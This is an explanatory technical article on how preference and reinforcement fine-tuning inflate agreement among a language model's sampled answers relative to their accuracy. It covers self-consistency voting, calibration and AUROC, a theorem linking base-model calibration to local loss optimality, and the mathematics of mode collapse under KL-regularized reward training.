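# How preference and reinforcement fine-tuning change what agreement among a model's samples tells you

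## Sample agreement, vote share and the stages of tuning

Sample agreement is the degree to which a language model gives the same final answer when asked the same question many times. Developers and researchers often use it as a measure of confidence. If most of the answers match, they trust the common answer, and if the answers vary widely, they look for help elsewhere or discard the result. *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2022) gave the practice its present form, using models trained mainly to predict text. Most models in use today have also been trained on human preferences or automatic rewards, which can make their answers agree more often without making them correct more often.

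### Sampling and counting

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the text so far, it computes a score for every possible next token and converts the scores into probabilities. A program draws one token at random according to these probabilities and appends it to the text. Both steps repeat until the answer is complete. Because the draws are random, two runs on the same question can produce different answers.

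How much a model's samples differ depends on a setting called the temperature, T. The program divides every score by T before converting the scores to probabilities, which is equivalent to raising each probability to the power 1/T and rescaling so that they add up to one. T = 1 leaves the probabilities unchanged. At T = 0.5, two tokens with probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4 move to 0.69 and 0.31. In the limit as T approaches zero, known as greedy decoding, the program always picks the most probable token, and repeated runs give essentially the same text. Agreement therefore depends partly on the temperature, and raw vote shares from different temperatures are not strictly comparable. Wang and colleagues sampled at 0.5 and 0.7, while Del, Kängsepp and colleagues (2026), in *How Uncertainty Estimation Scales with Sampling in Reasoning Models*, followed the developers' recommendations and used 1.0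 for one model and 0.6 for two others.

Models now usually write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before the final answer. Two samples can reach the same answer through different reasoning, so only the final answer is counted. A parsing program extracts it, for instance by taking the first number after the words "The answer is", or the contents of a box that the prompt asked for. Some responses contain no usable answer. *When Does Overriding the Majority Vote Help?* (Ma and Zhang, 2026) excludes these responses from the vote, which can change the vote share. For example, 12 matching answers are 75% of 16 responses but 86% of the 14 usable ones. Free-form answers must first be grouped by meaning, since "Paris" and "the French capital" are the same answer.

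*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025), a textbook on post-training, includes the question "What is the sum of all prime numbers less than 20?" If a model answers it 16 times, twelve samples might end in 77, three in 78 (counting 1 as a prime) and one in 58 (leaving out 19). The plurality answer, meaning the most frequent one, is then 77, and its vote share is 12/16, or 0.75. Choosing the plurality answer is called majority vote, or self-consistency, although the answer doesn't need a majority to win. If the samples had split 6, 5 and 5, the answer with six votes would have won with a share of 0.375. Here 77 is also correct, but the method picks the most frequent answer whether or not it is correct.

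The share of 0.75 estimates the probability that the model gives 77 at this temperature. With 16 independent samples, the standard error is about 0.11, so the same count would also be consistent with an underlying probability of 0.65 or 0.85. More samples shrink this error, but they don't help when the model's most probable answer is wrong. In that case, the vote converges on the wrong answer, as Bay and Yearick (2026) point out in *When More Sampling Hurts*.

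### What people use the share for

Sample agreement was originally used to choose answers. Wang and colleagues reasoned that a hard problem usually has several routes to its one correct answer, while mistakes are less likely to coincide. They drew 40 samples per question and took the most common answer. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, this raised the accuracy of Google's PaLM-540B from 56.5% with greedy decoding to 74.4%. Weighting each vote by the length-normalized probability the model assigned to the response gave 74.1%, so the probabilities added no useful information to the plain count.

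They also found that agreement correlated strongly with accuracy on GSM8K, and proposed treating low agreement as a warning that the model's answer may be unreliable. Most later uses of agreement are based on this observation. It came from prompting pretrained models, which the researchers did not fine-tune, before preference training was routine.

The idea spread partly because it needs only the model's outputs and partly because it worked better than some obvious alternatives. *Calibrating Large Language Models with Sample Consistency* (Lyu, Shridhar and colleagues, 2024) compared agreement with GPT-4's verbal statements of confidence, treating both as forecasts of whether an answer is right. The mean squared error was 0.119 for agreement and 0.154 for the better of two kinds of verbal statement. Systems now use agreement to decide when to accept an answer and when to abstain, when to pass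 a question to a more expensive model, and how many more samples to draw. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) lists all of these uses as established practice.

Agreement among samples can also replace an answer key in training. In *test-time reinforcement learning*, the method of *TTRL* (2025), a model trains on questions without supplied answers. The program samples several responses, treats the plurality answer as correct, and gives a reward of 1 to every response that matches it and 0 to the rest. In the prime-number example, twelve responses would earn the reward, as they would if all twelve had wrongly counted 1 as a prime and answered 78. *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two ways such a label can be wrong: the small number of samples may have produced an accidental winner,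 or the model's true majority answer may itself be wrong. The second error generally can't be detected without an outside source of correct answers.

### The stages of training

Pretraining comes first and uses by far the most data. The model reads trillions of tokens and adjusts its parameters to raise the average log-probability of each next token given the text before it. Wang, Ramnath and colleagues (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training*, a survey, note that this is equivalent to minimizing the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another, between the training text and the model. The target, in other words, is to match the frequencies in the text. The result is a base model, which continues documents and may respond to a question about the capital of France with a similar question about Germany. (Usage varies.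 Ma and Zhang call a fully trained reasoning model the "base" when it supplies the first vote.)

Post-training is all training after pretraining. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) keeps the next-token objective but changes the training text to chosen examples of prompts with good responses. The model learns the question-and-answer format and whatever habits the examples contain.

Preference fine-tuning starts from comparisons. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people or a judge model look at two responses to the same prompt and pick the better one. A separate reward model learns to predict these choices. The language model then writes responses, receives the reward model's scores, and changes so as to maximize

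average reward − β × KL(tuned model ‖ starting model).

The second term is a penalty for drifting from the starting model, and a larger β keeps the tuned model closer to it. Direct preference optimization (DPO) optimizes the same objective without a separate reward model. It trains directly on the stored pairs. For each response, it measures the change in log-probability from the starting model, and training widens the gap between the chosen response's change and the rejected one's. Because only this gap matters, the log-probabilities of the two responses can both fall, as long as the rejected one's falls further.

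In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), an automatic checker replaces the reward model. For the prime-number question, it compares the extracted answer with 77 and returns 1 or 0, and for a programming task it runs tests. The training loop samples several responses to each question, updates the model to make the correct ones more likely, and repeats. Lambert explains that SFT typically passes over its data once or twice, while RLVR may go over the same few questions hundreds or thousands of times.

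Pretraining rewards a model for matching the distribution of its training text, including its variety. Under RLVR, a response of 77 earns full reward regardless of the other fifteen samples, so the average reward is highest when all sixteen are 77. Only the KL penalty, if there is one, keeps the model close to its earlier distribution of answers.

Training recipes combine the stages in different ways. The open model family Olmo 3 is a convenient example because its developers released the intermediate versions. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026) follows 13 of them, all with about seven billion parameters and the same base model. The "Think" line goes through SFT, DPO and then reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards and no KL penalty. The "Instruct" line branches off after the Think line's SFT stage and has its own SFT and DPO data. Six other versions skip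 SFT and DPO and apply reinforcement learning directly to the base model. By comparing these versions, researchers can investigate which stage changed the agreement among samples, which they couldn't determine from a single finished model.

### Calibration, discrimination and voting gain

A vote share is calibrated if it matches accuracy: among all the answers with a share of 0.75, three quarters are right. This is a property of a collection of answers, so no single question can confirm or refute it. The usual measure is expected calibration error (ECE). One sorts the answers into bins by vote share, takes the absolute difference between average share and accuracy in each bin, and averages the differences, weighting each bin by its number of answers:

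ECE = Σ (answers in bin ÷ all answers) × |accuracy in bin − average share in bin|.

Suppose a model answers 100 questions. On 60 of them, the vote share averages 0.9 and 45 answers are right, an accuracy of 0.75. On the other 40, the vote share averages 0.5 and 16 answers are right, an accuracy of 0.4. The differences between average vote share and accuracy are 0.15 and 0.10, so the ECE is 0.6 × 0.15 + 0.4 × 0.10 = 0.13.

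ECE has known weaknesses. Its value depends on where the bins begin and end, and a signal that always equals the overall accuracy gets a perfect score of zero even though it can't distinguish right answers from wrong ones. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026), in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, therefore describe it alongside the Brier score, the mean squared difference between the confidence and the outcome (1 for right, 0 for wrong). That is the measure behind the GPT-4 comparison above. Vote shares add another difficulty. On a four-option question, the plurality share cannot fall below 0.25, and even a model that guesses at random will usually land somewhat above that, because in a limited sample some option nearly always gets more than a quarter of the votes.

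Discrimination is how well the share ranks right answers above wrong ones. Its usual measure is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) explains AUROC as the fraction of bets won by someone who repeatedly draws one right and one wrong answer at random and bets that the right one has the higher confidence. A value of 0.5 is no better than a coin flip, and 1 is perfect. The formula in *Confidence Is Not a Promise* (2026) counts a tie as half a win. This matters here because 16 samples allow at most 16 different shares, so many answers will tie.

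A model can have one of the two properties and completely lack the other. In the table below, two invented models each answer the same four questions 16 times, and both get the first two right.

| Question | Plurality answer | Vote share, model A | Vote share, model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | right | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| 2 | right | 0.94 | 0.50 |
| 3 | wrong | 0.88 | 0.50 |
| 4 | wrong | 0.81 | 0.50 |
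| AUROC | | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| ECE (ten equal bins) | | 0.44 | 0.00 |

Model A ranks the answers perfectly but is badly calibrated. After checking a few of its answers, a user can set a cut-off at 0.9 and accept only right ones, but would be badly misled by reading 0.81 as an 81% chance of being right. Model B's numbers are correct on average but don't distinguish one question from another.

*Calibration-Constrained Diagnostics for Evaluating LLM Self-Evaluation* (2026) notes that no strictly increasing rescaling of the confidence values changes AUROC. If training raises every vote share but keeps their order, vote share still separates right answers from wrong ones as well as before, and some labelled questions are enough to correct the values. But if training pushes both right and wrong answers to 16 votes out of 16, they tie, and no rescaling can separate them.

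In real models, the AUROC of the vote share falls well between its values for the two invented models. Del and colleagues tested three reasoning models on 17 tasks. With eight samples per question, the AUROC averaged 0.79 in mathematics, 0.76 in other scientific and technical subjects and 0.71 in the humanities; with two samples, the figures were 0.71, 0.67 and 0.63. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (2026) simulates a well-calibrated confidence signal with an AUROC of around 0.71, where a quarter of the answers are wrong. In the simulation, reducing the error rate to 5% by withholding low-confidence answers also withholds 52% of the correct ones.

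Voting gain is the accuracy of the plurality answer minus the accuracy of a single answer. If the right answer has a probability of 0.4 and two wrong ones have 0.3 each, a single sample is right 40% of the time, while a vote over very many samples is almost always right. If the right answer has a probability of 0.3 and one wrong answer has 0.5, a large vote nearly always fails, and the gain is negative. *When Can Voting Help, Hurt, or Change Course?* (2026) explains that with only two possible outcomes, the dividing line between gain and loss is a probability of one half. It also cites a case in which GPT-3.5's accuracy on multiple-choice physics questions rose and then fell as the number of votes grew. This can happen when a test mixes easy questions, on which voting reaches its full benefit after a few votes, with questions on which a wrong answer is slightly ahead and accuracy falls more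 slowly.

A model that gives the same answer every time has a voting gain of zero, whether that answer is right or wrong. A smaller gain after tuning therefore does not by itself show that tuning did harm, since the accuracy of single answers may have risen toward that of the vote.

Pass@k is the chance that at least one of k samples is correct. A correct answer with a probability of 0.1 appears at least once in 16 independent samples 81% of the time, but it will rarely win a vote against a more common wrong answer. Ma and Zhang tested three reasoning models on 150 competition mathematics questions, taking a vote over 16 responses. The vote was right in 78.4% of cases, and at least one response was correct in 87.7%. When the vote was wrong, none of the responses was correct more than half the time.

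Suppose a base model's vote share averages 0.75 and its plurality answers are right 75% of the time, and post-training raises the average share to 0.95. If accuracy has also risen to 95%, the higher share reflects a real improvement. If accuracy is still 75%, perhaps because training has mostly moved probability towards answers the model already favoured (an effect known as sharpening), the share overstates accuracy by 20 points, and a rule that accepts every answer with a share above 0.9 will now accept errors that it used to reject. The samples agree equally often in both cases, so telling them apart requires measuring accuracy before and after tuning, and checking whether the remaining disagreement still falls on the questions that the model gets wrong.

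## Why pretraining ties vote share to accuracy

The pretraining objective contains no term for agreement among answers, so there is no obvious reason why a base model's vote share should match its accuracy. In *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) argue that a mismatch between the two is a flaw in the model's predictions of text. Training for better predictions should therefore remove the mismatch, as long as the model can estimate from the question alone how its own answers will be distributed.

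### From texts to answer classes

The theory starts with a *collapsing function*, B, which maps a question and a complete response to one of K answer classes. For example, it puts "Paris" and "It's Paris" in the same class. In the experiments, a parsing program does this for most mathematical answers. For the remaining responses, a second language model extracts the short answer and, outside mathematics, groups answers that mean the same thing.

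Together, a language model and a collapsing function form a classifier. Its probability for class k, given question x, is the total probability of all the responses z that B puts in that class:

π(k | x) = Σ p(z | x), over all responses z with B(x, z) = k.

The classifier predicts the most probable class, and its confidence is that class's probability. With unlimited samples at temperature 1, this confidence equals the vote share of the plurality answer. Nakkiran and colleagues estimate this confidence from 50 samples. They call a model semantically calibrated if the confidence is calibrated, where the top class counts as right if it matches the reference answer's class.

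The temperature has to be 1 because pretraining fits the model's distribution at that temperature. Cao, Valiant and Liang (2025), in *On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models*, found that lowering base models' temperature raised their loss on human text. An argument that depends on low loss therefore doesn't apply at the temperatures of 0.5 to 0.7 common in voting.

### What a mismatch costs

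The pretraining loss, called log loss or cross-entropy, is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the actual text. In Nakkiran and colleagues' example, a model has a vote share of 0.7 on a set of questions but is right on only 60% of them. Multiplying the probability of every response in the top class by 6/7, and that of every other response by 4/3, lowers the top class's share to 0.6 and keeps the total probability at one.

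On the 60% of questions where the top class is right, this raises the loss by ln(7/6), or 0.154. On the other 40%, it lowers the loss by ln(4/3), or 0.288. The average change is 0.6 × 0.154 − 0.4 × 0.288 = −0.023, so the loss falls overall. The correction lowers the share equally on every question in the set, so it doesn't require knowing which answers are wrong. If the model had been right 80% of the time, raising the share would have reduced the loss.

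Correcting a small mismatch lowers the loss much less. With a share of 0.70 and an accuracy of 0.68, the best correction of this kind lowers it by only about 0.001. Pretraining therefore discourages large mismatches strongly and small ones only weakly, so we should expect approximate calibration at best.

### Calibration as local optimality

Log loss is a *proper loss*, meaning that its average is lowest when the predicted probabilities equal the true ones. Real models never reach that minimum, so this fact alone doesn't explain calibration. Błasiok, Gopalan and colleagues (2023) showed in *When Does Optimizing a Proper Loss Yield Calibration?* that a weaker condition is enough. A predictor of yes-or-no outcomes is perfectly calibrated exactly when no rule for changing its output, such as "replace 0.7 with 0.6", lowers its average loss. If events with a forecast of 0.7 happen 60% of the time,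 that rule lowers the loss. If they happen 70% of the time, 0.7 is already the best single number for those cases. A predictor can meet this condition and still be far from the best possible one.

Nakkiran and colleagues extend the result to language models. Their corrections multiply the probability of every response in the top class by e^τ and then rescale all the probabilities to add up to one. The number τ lies between −1 and 1 and depends only on the vote share. (In the example above, e^τ is 9/14 and τ is about −0.44.) A model is *locally loss-optimal* if none of these corrections lowers its average loss. They prove that, for any model, any collapsing function and any distribution of questions and reference answers, the vote share is perfectly calibrated if and only if the model is locally loss-optimal.

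The proof uses the slope of the loss with respect to τ. At τ = 0, this slope equals the vote share minus the accuracy, which is 0.7 − 0.6 = 0.1 in the example. If the slope isn't zero, a small step in one direction lowers the loss. If it is zero, no step lowers the loss, because the loss is a convex function of τ and a flat point is its minimum. An approximate version of the theorem links near-calibration to near-optimality. *Calibration, Entropy Rates, and Memory in Language Models* (2019) used the same reweighting earlier to calibrate a language model to a chosen function of its text while also improving the model.

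Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, use a simpler relative of this argument. They rescale the probability of every text whose probability exceeds a fixed threshold, and show that some rescaling lowers the loss unless the model's texts exceed the threshold as often as real texts do. Their main conclusion is that a calibrated base model must make errors on facts with no learnable pattern. If 20% of the birthdays in the training data appear exactly once, they expect the model to get at least 20% of birthdays wrong. Calibration therefore doesn't prevent errors, but it does keep the vote share from misstating how common they are.

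The theorem also doesn't cover discrimination, since model B in the earlier table meets its condition perfectly despite having the same vote share on every question. It covers only the plurality answer, so a less common answer with 10% of the votes need not be right 10% of the time. Nakkiran and colleagues prove a similar equivalence for the probabilities of all the classes at once, but they don't expect real models to meet its condition, because the necessary corrections form too large a family to learn.

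### The unproved steps

We still need to show that actual base models are locally loss-optimal. Nakkiran and colleagues fully prove only the equivalence. They connect it to real models through two further steps, supporting each with a proof of a weaker claim.

One step in the argument assumes that if a correction is easy for the network to learn and would lower the loss, pretraining will already have found it. Błasiok and colleagues suggested several reasons to believe this. For instance, a few extra layers could carry out a simple correction, so developers who could improve a leading model that way would probably have done so. They call another version of the argument, about what the training algorithm itself would find, "informal and speculative". *Loss Minimization Yields Multicalibration for Large Neural Networks* (2023) shows that networks which come close to the lowest loss possible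 at their size are calibrated, even within many subgroups of cases. But it doesn't show that ordinary training comes that close.

The assumption fails for some simpler models. Błasiok and colleagues give the example of logistic regression, which fits an S-shaped curve, on two overlapping groups. One group is spread evenly from −3 to 1 and the other from −1 to 3, so the true probability of belonging to the second group rises in steps from 0 to 0.5 to 1. No S-shaped curve can follow these steps, so even the one with the lowest loss is badly calibrated. A deep network can represent the correction that the curve needs.

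Calibration on new questions requires local optimality on new text, but training lowers the loss on the training text. Older image classifiers were trained repeatedly on small datasets until they fitted them almost perfectly, and many became overconfident. Language-model developers use vast datasets and, as Nakkiran and colleagues point out, stop training before the loss on held-out text starts to rise.

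Strictly, the argument applies only to questions from the training distribution. Nakkiran and colleagues extend it to test sets by assuming that pretraining data are broad enough for a model to behave as if it had trained on each one. They expect exceptions, such as TruthfulQA, a collection of questions about common misconceptions. If the training text often repeats a misconception, a base model may give it a large vote share, which would reflect how often people write it.

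### Predicting the answer before writing it

The other unproved step concerns which corrections are easy to learn. A correction to the vote share applies to whole responses, but a model can only change the probabilities of single tokens. Nakkiran and colleagues show that the corrected probability of a token is proportional to

original probability × [1 + (e^τ − 1) × g],

where g is the probability that the response will end in the top class if it continues with this token.

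Suppose a model asked "What is the capital of Australia?" gives Canberra a share of 0.7 and should lower it to 0.6. Each city name counts as one token here. If the response starts with "Canberra", g is 1 and the bracket is 9/14. If it starts with "Sydney", g is 0 and the bracket is 1. If it starts with "The", the answer is not yet determined, so g is 0.7 and the bracket is 0.75. After rescaling, the probability of "Canberra" falls by a seventh, that of "Sydney" rises by a third, and that of "The" is unchanged. In a response that starts with "The", the correction comes when the model names the city.

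The formula is simple, but it needs g at every token and, before the first token, the overall vote share, which determines τ. Nakkiran and colleagues prove that if the network can supply both, a small additional circuit can carry out the correction, but they do not prove that training would find this circuit. The condition concerns only the model's own answers, so a model can meet it without being able to identify the correct answer. For a question about a capital city, the spread of the model's answers is usually predictable from the question.

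A long chain of thought breaks the condition. In a word problem that takes six steps of arithmetic, the final number depends on intermediate results that don't exist when the response begins, so the model can't give the answer immediately or predict its vote share. By the end of a chain that reaches 42, g is close to 1 or 0, but nothing in the chain shows whether 42 is the plurality answer or what share of the other chains would reach it. If 42 has a share of 0.6 and answers with that share are right 95% of the time, raising the share would lower the loss, but the network lacks the information to do it. Nakkiran and colleagues found that when base models reasoned through grade-school mathematics, the plurality answer's vote share was much lower than its accuracy, even though the answer was almost always right.

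Cao and colleagues found a similar limit in ordinary prose. A well-fitted model's average uncertainty per token in its own text (the entropy) should equal its log loss on human text. In base models with up to 72 billion parameters, the entropy instead rose as the text grew longer, and larger models were hardly better. At the rate they consider typical for prose, cutting the error to a tenth would take ten billion times as much data, so scale alone evidently doesn't remove every such flaw. They prove that a correction could remove the error without raising the loss, but here too it requires a forecast of text that the model hasn't written yet, namely how uncertain the rest of the text would be after each candidate token.

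### A test with small adapters

Nakkiran and colleagues measured this condition in five Qwen2.5 base models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters. They asked each model to answer GSM8K questions in three styles: a word or number, a full sentence, or a chain of thought. For each of the 15 combinations of model and style, they sampled 50 responses per question and reduced each response to its final answer. They then trained the model to produce those answers directly from the question, using LoRA, a method that keeps a model's weights fixed and trains a small set of additional ones, called an adapter. For the chain-of-thought style, the adapted model had to predict the answer the original model's reasoning would reach, without writing out the reasoning.

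On 2,000 questions held out from training, they measured the KL divergence between the adapter's predictions and the model's actual answer distribution, and compared it with the original model's calibration error. Where the adapter predicted the answers well, the original model was also well calibrated. Both the divergence and the calibration error were large only for chain-of-thought answers and for the smallest model answering in full sentences.

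Without that last case, any difference between reasoning and answering directly could explain the result. Still, that case is only one point in a test of one model family on one dataset. *Semantic Calibration Prevails Where Token Confidence Fails* (2026), a benchmark of long scientific answers, treats calibration in multi-step reasoning as an open question. The adapter test doesn't require knowing the correct answers, so a developer could use it to estimate whether a base model's vote shares are likely to be calibrated on unlabelled questions.

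### What the theory predicts for tuned models

Nakkiran and colleagues derive three predictions, which they went on to test in more than 650 evaluations:

1. Base models that answer directly should be calibrated, whether they reply in a word or a sentence. The size of the model plays no explicit part in the argument.
2. Models trained with RLHF, DPO or RLVR have no guarantee of calibration.
3. Chain of thought can disrupt calibration, even in a base model, when the question alone doesn't reveal the likely answers.

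The argument for pretraining also applies to SFT, because SFT keeps the log loss. The reference is now the chosen example answers. The caution about small datasets matters more for SFT, because a model can fit a few thousand examples much more closely than it fits new questions.

The theory makes only a weak prediction about reward training. The equivalence theorem holds for every model, however it was trained, so a reward-trained model is still calibrated exactly when no correction to its vote share would lower its log loss. But reward training is not designed to lower that loss, so there is no reason to expect local optimality. The model could be calibrated anyway, and Nakkiran and colleagues say their theory "does not preclude it". When they write in the abstract of the conference version that instruction tuning "systematically" breaks calibration, they are reporting an experimental finding.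 The theory also does not predict whether the share will be too high or too low. Explaining why it is usually too high requires analyzing the reward objectives.

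## How preference and reward training raise vote share without raising accuracy

Preference fine-tuning maximizes average reward minus β times the KL divergence from the starting model (the reference model). The optimal distribution has an exact formula that doesn't depend on the network or the training algorithm. At the usual values of β, small differences in reward become very large differences in probability. If rewards favour an answer more strongly than its chance of being right warrants, its vote share will overstate its accuracy.

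### The tilted distribution

Write r(y) for the reward of response y. Now define a new distribution by multiplying each response's reference probability by an exponential of its reward:

π*(y) = π_ref(y) × exp(r(y)/β) ÷ Z,

where Z makes the probabilities add up to one. Solving for the reward gives r(y) = β ln[π*(y)/π_ref(y)] + β ln Z. If we substitute this into the training objective for any model π, the reference probabilities cancel:

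average reward − β × KL(π ‖ π_ref) = β ln Z − β × KL(π ‖ π*).

The term β ln Z is the same for every model, and a KL divergence is never negative, so the objective is highest when π equals π*. DPO has the same optimum. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (Korbak, Perez and Buckley, 2022) treats the reference model as a prior that the reward updates, and points out that maximizing reward without a penalty leaves a degenerate distribution.

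For any two responses, the formula reduces to a rule about odds:

new odds = reference odds × exp(reward difference ÷ β).

*Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* (Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) reports that developers typically set β between 0.01 and 0.1. A reward difference of 0.1 multiplies the odds of the higher-reward response over the lower-reward one by 2.7 at β = 0.1 and by about 22,000 at β = 0.01. At β = 0.001, another common setting, the factor exceeds 10^43.

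Researchers often call the result mode collapse, where a mode is a high-probability response or cluster of similar responses. Taken literally, the term is too strong. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) includes a proof that every response with nonzero probability under the reference model still has nonzero probability at the optimum. But a response with a probability of one in a million will almost never appear in 16 samples.

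### Majorities among raters

Reward models in RLHF usually assume that the log-odds of a rater preferring one response to another equal the difference between their rewards. If 80% of raters prefer response y, the odds are 4 to 1 and the reward difference is ln 4, or 1.39. Dividing by β = 0.1 and taking the exponential gives 4^10, about a million. Slocum and colleagues state the general result for two responses, where a proportion p of raters prefers y:

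π(y) ∝ π_ref(y) × p^(1/β).

If the reference model gave the two responses equal probability, the tuned model would produce y 99.9999% of the time. Only β = 1 would reproduce the raters' 80–20 split.

Slocum and colleagues are mainly concerned with social opinions, where this effect suppresses minority views, but they expect it to harm calibration too. Suppose raters split 60–40 between two answers to each of many factual questions, and the more popular answer is right 60% of the time. If the model starts with equal probabilities, training it to the optimum at β = 0.1 turns the raters' odds of 1.5 into model odds of 1.5^10, or about 58. The popular answer's vote share is then 98%, while its accuracy is still 60%. The raters' split was a usable measure of uncertainty, but the model's vote share no longer reflects it. Collecting more comparisons only estimates the same split more precisely.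 *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) notes that such effects persist as preference datasets grow.

Amplification can also be useful. In the preference dataset that Slocum and colleagues used, raters disagreed 37% of the time, and much of this was probably random error. If each rater independently has a 60% chance of recognizing the right answer, the majority of a large group is almost always right, so a vote share of 98% is closer than 60% to the probability that the majority answer is right. Whether amplification causes overconfidence therefore depends on why the raters disagree.

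Researchers disagree about which part of the objective causes the collapse. Slocum and colleagues attribute it to the KL penalty, because one weight, β, controls both how strongly the penalty encourages variety and how closely it keeps the model to the reference. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) attributes it to the reward term, which the penalty only counteracts. Both accounts fit the formula. Without the penalty the collapse would be complete, so the pressure toward collapse must come from the reward term, but raising β to restore variety also ties the model more closely to the reference.

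### A preference for typical text

Raters could also make answers more uniform without any split of opinion. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, argue that people prefer familiar and predictable text, and that this preference enters the reward. They use a base model's log-probability to measure how typical a response is, and write

reward = true usefulness + α ln π_ref(y) + noise,

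where α is the strength of the bias. Inserting this into the tilted distribution gives

π*(y) ∝ π_ref(y)^γ × exp(true usefulness ÷ β), with γ = 1 + α/β.

Any positive α makes γ greater than one. Among equally useful responses, the second factor is constant, so the optimum raises the reference probabilities to the power γ and rescales them. This resembles lowering the temperature to 1/γ, except that the power applies to whole responses instead of single tokens.

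To test for the bias, Zhang and colleagues used HelpSteer, a dataset in which raters scored responses separately for correctness and overall helpfulness. They formed 6,874 pairs of responses to the same prompt with equal correctness scores, and checked whether raters scored the more typical response as more helpful. *Verbalized Sampling* reports a fitted α of 0.57 using log-probabilities from Llama 3.1 405B and 0.65 using those from GLM 4.5, each with an uncertainty of 0.07. Both values are clearly above zero, so raters favoured typical text even when correctness was equal.

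The size of the effect is much less certain. Zhang and colleagues fitted α to log-probabilities per token, but their formula uses the log-probability of the whole response. If raters respond to the average log-probability per token, an α of 0.57 shrinks to 0.0057 for a 100-token response, and γ is 1.06 at β = 0.1. For a single-token answer, γ would be 6.7 at the same β.

SFT does not use comparisons, so this bias cannot enter through them. In the experiments of *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs*, SFT produced too little or too much variety depending on the model and the dataset. *Power Distribution Bridges Sampling, Self-Reward RL, and Self-Distillation* (2026) derives a similar power law for reinforcement learning that uses the model's own log-probability as the reward.

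### Rewards for correct answers

RLVR has no raters, so neither of these biases applies. But Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) point out in *Beyond Binary Rewards* that a reward of 1 or 0 treats a lucky guess and a well-founded answer alike. A model gets no reward for spreading its samples in proportion to its uncertainty.

Fan (2026), in *Beyond Sharpening*, gives an example with a group of questions that a model can't yet tell apart. The usual method leads to answer A, which is right for 70% of them. The other 30% contain a subtle condition that makes B right. Since the model can't detect the condition, it has to use the same answer probabilities for the whole group. If it gives A with probability q, its average reward is

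0.7q + 0.3(1 − q) = 0.3 + 0.4q,

which is highest at q = 1. A model with q = 0.7 has a calibrated vote share and earns 0.58, while one that always answers A earns 0.70. In both cases a large vote chooses A and is right 70% of the time. Training has raised the vote share from 0.7 to 1 and left the vote's accuracy where it was.

A KL penalty reduces this effect only a little. Averaged over the group, the reward is 0.7 for A and 0.3 for B. If the reference model gives A its calibrated share of 70%, then training with β = 0.1 raises the odds of A from 7/3 to 7/3 × e^4, or about 127, and A's share to 99.2%.

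Fan also splits the reward into two parts. For a question on which the model gives each answer a with probability q(a),

average reward = ½ × [2q(correct) − Σ q(a)²] + ½ × Σ q(a)².

The expression in brackets is a version of the Brier score for a whole distribution of answers, where higher is better. For questions the model can't tell apart, it is highest when the answer probabilities match how often each answer is right. The other part, which doesn't depend on the correct answer, is half the chance that two independent samples agree. In the 70–30 group, moving from q = 0.7 to q = 1 lowers the Brier part from 0.29 to 0.20 but raises the agreement part from 0.29 to 0.50. A reward for correctness therefore includes a reward for agreement, which other methods use on its own. The two parts conflict only across questions the model can't tell apart, because on a single question with a known answer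 both are highest when every sample is correct.

Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a widely used RLVR algorithm, takes each response's reward, subtracts the average for a group of responses to the same question, and divides the result by the group's standard deviation. Fan shows that this division strengthens the agreement part, and that the push on an answer grows without limit as the answer's probability approaches one.

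Ma, Wen and colleagues (2026) state in *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* that any optimal solution of a correctness-only objective puts all its probability on one response. Their proof shows only that such a solution is one of the optimal ones, because any mixture of correct responses also earns full reward. They also trained Qwen3-8B with GRPO and tested it on competition problems from AIME 2024. The model's average confidence, which is not the same as vote share, rose from about 0.88 to above 0.98. Accuracy improved, but the part of the model's calibration error due to overconfidence also grew, from 0.312 to 0.362.

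Damani and colleagues trained a seven-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 base model on HotpotQA, a set of questions that require combining facts from several paragraphs. On that dataset, accuracy rose from 39.7% to 63.0% and the calibration error of the model's stated confidence fell from 0.53 to 0.37. On six other datasets, average accuracy rose only from 53.3% to 53.9%, while the calibration error rose from 0.40 to 0.46. These figures are again not vote shares, but they show that stated confidence became less reliable on tasks where training barely improved accuracy.

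A direct comparison of training methods also suggests that the training objective is the cause. In *Know When You're Wrong*, Xie, Liu and Yao (2026) trained an already tuned Qwen3 model with SFT, GRPO and DPO on the same tasks. SFT reduced the calibration error of the model's token probabilities from 0.163 to 0.034, whereas GRPO and DPO made its confidence less reliable.

### Collapse as the correct solution

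GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025) show in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* that better optimization or more compute often wouldn't preserve variety, because the distribution that the objective specifies is itself concentrated. According to the paper's 2026 conference version, this holds whichever algorithm carries out the optimization.

The paper identifies two common settings in which this happens. In the first, rewards vary and β is small, so the exponential concentrates probability on the responses with the highest rewards. In the second, several correct responses earn the same reward, so the ratios between their probabilities stay the same as in the reference model for every β. If one correct response starts out 15 times as probable as another, it is still 15 times as probable at the optimum. A smaller β suppresses wrong responses but doesn't change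 this ratio.

If the rarer response has the higher reward, the value of β decides which one leads. In one of GX-Chen and colleagues' simulations, the more common response has a log-probability of −4.05 and a reward of 0.75, and the rarer one has a log-probability of −5.95 and a reward of 1. The two are equally probable at the optimum when

β = (1 − 0.75) ÷ (5.95 − 4.05) = 0.132.

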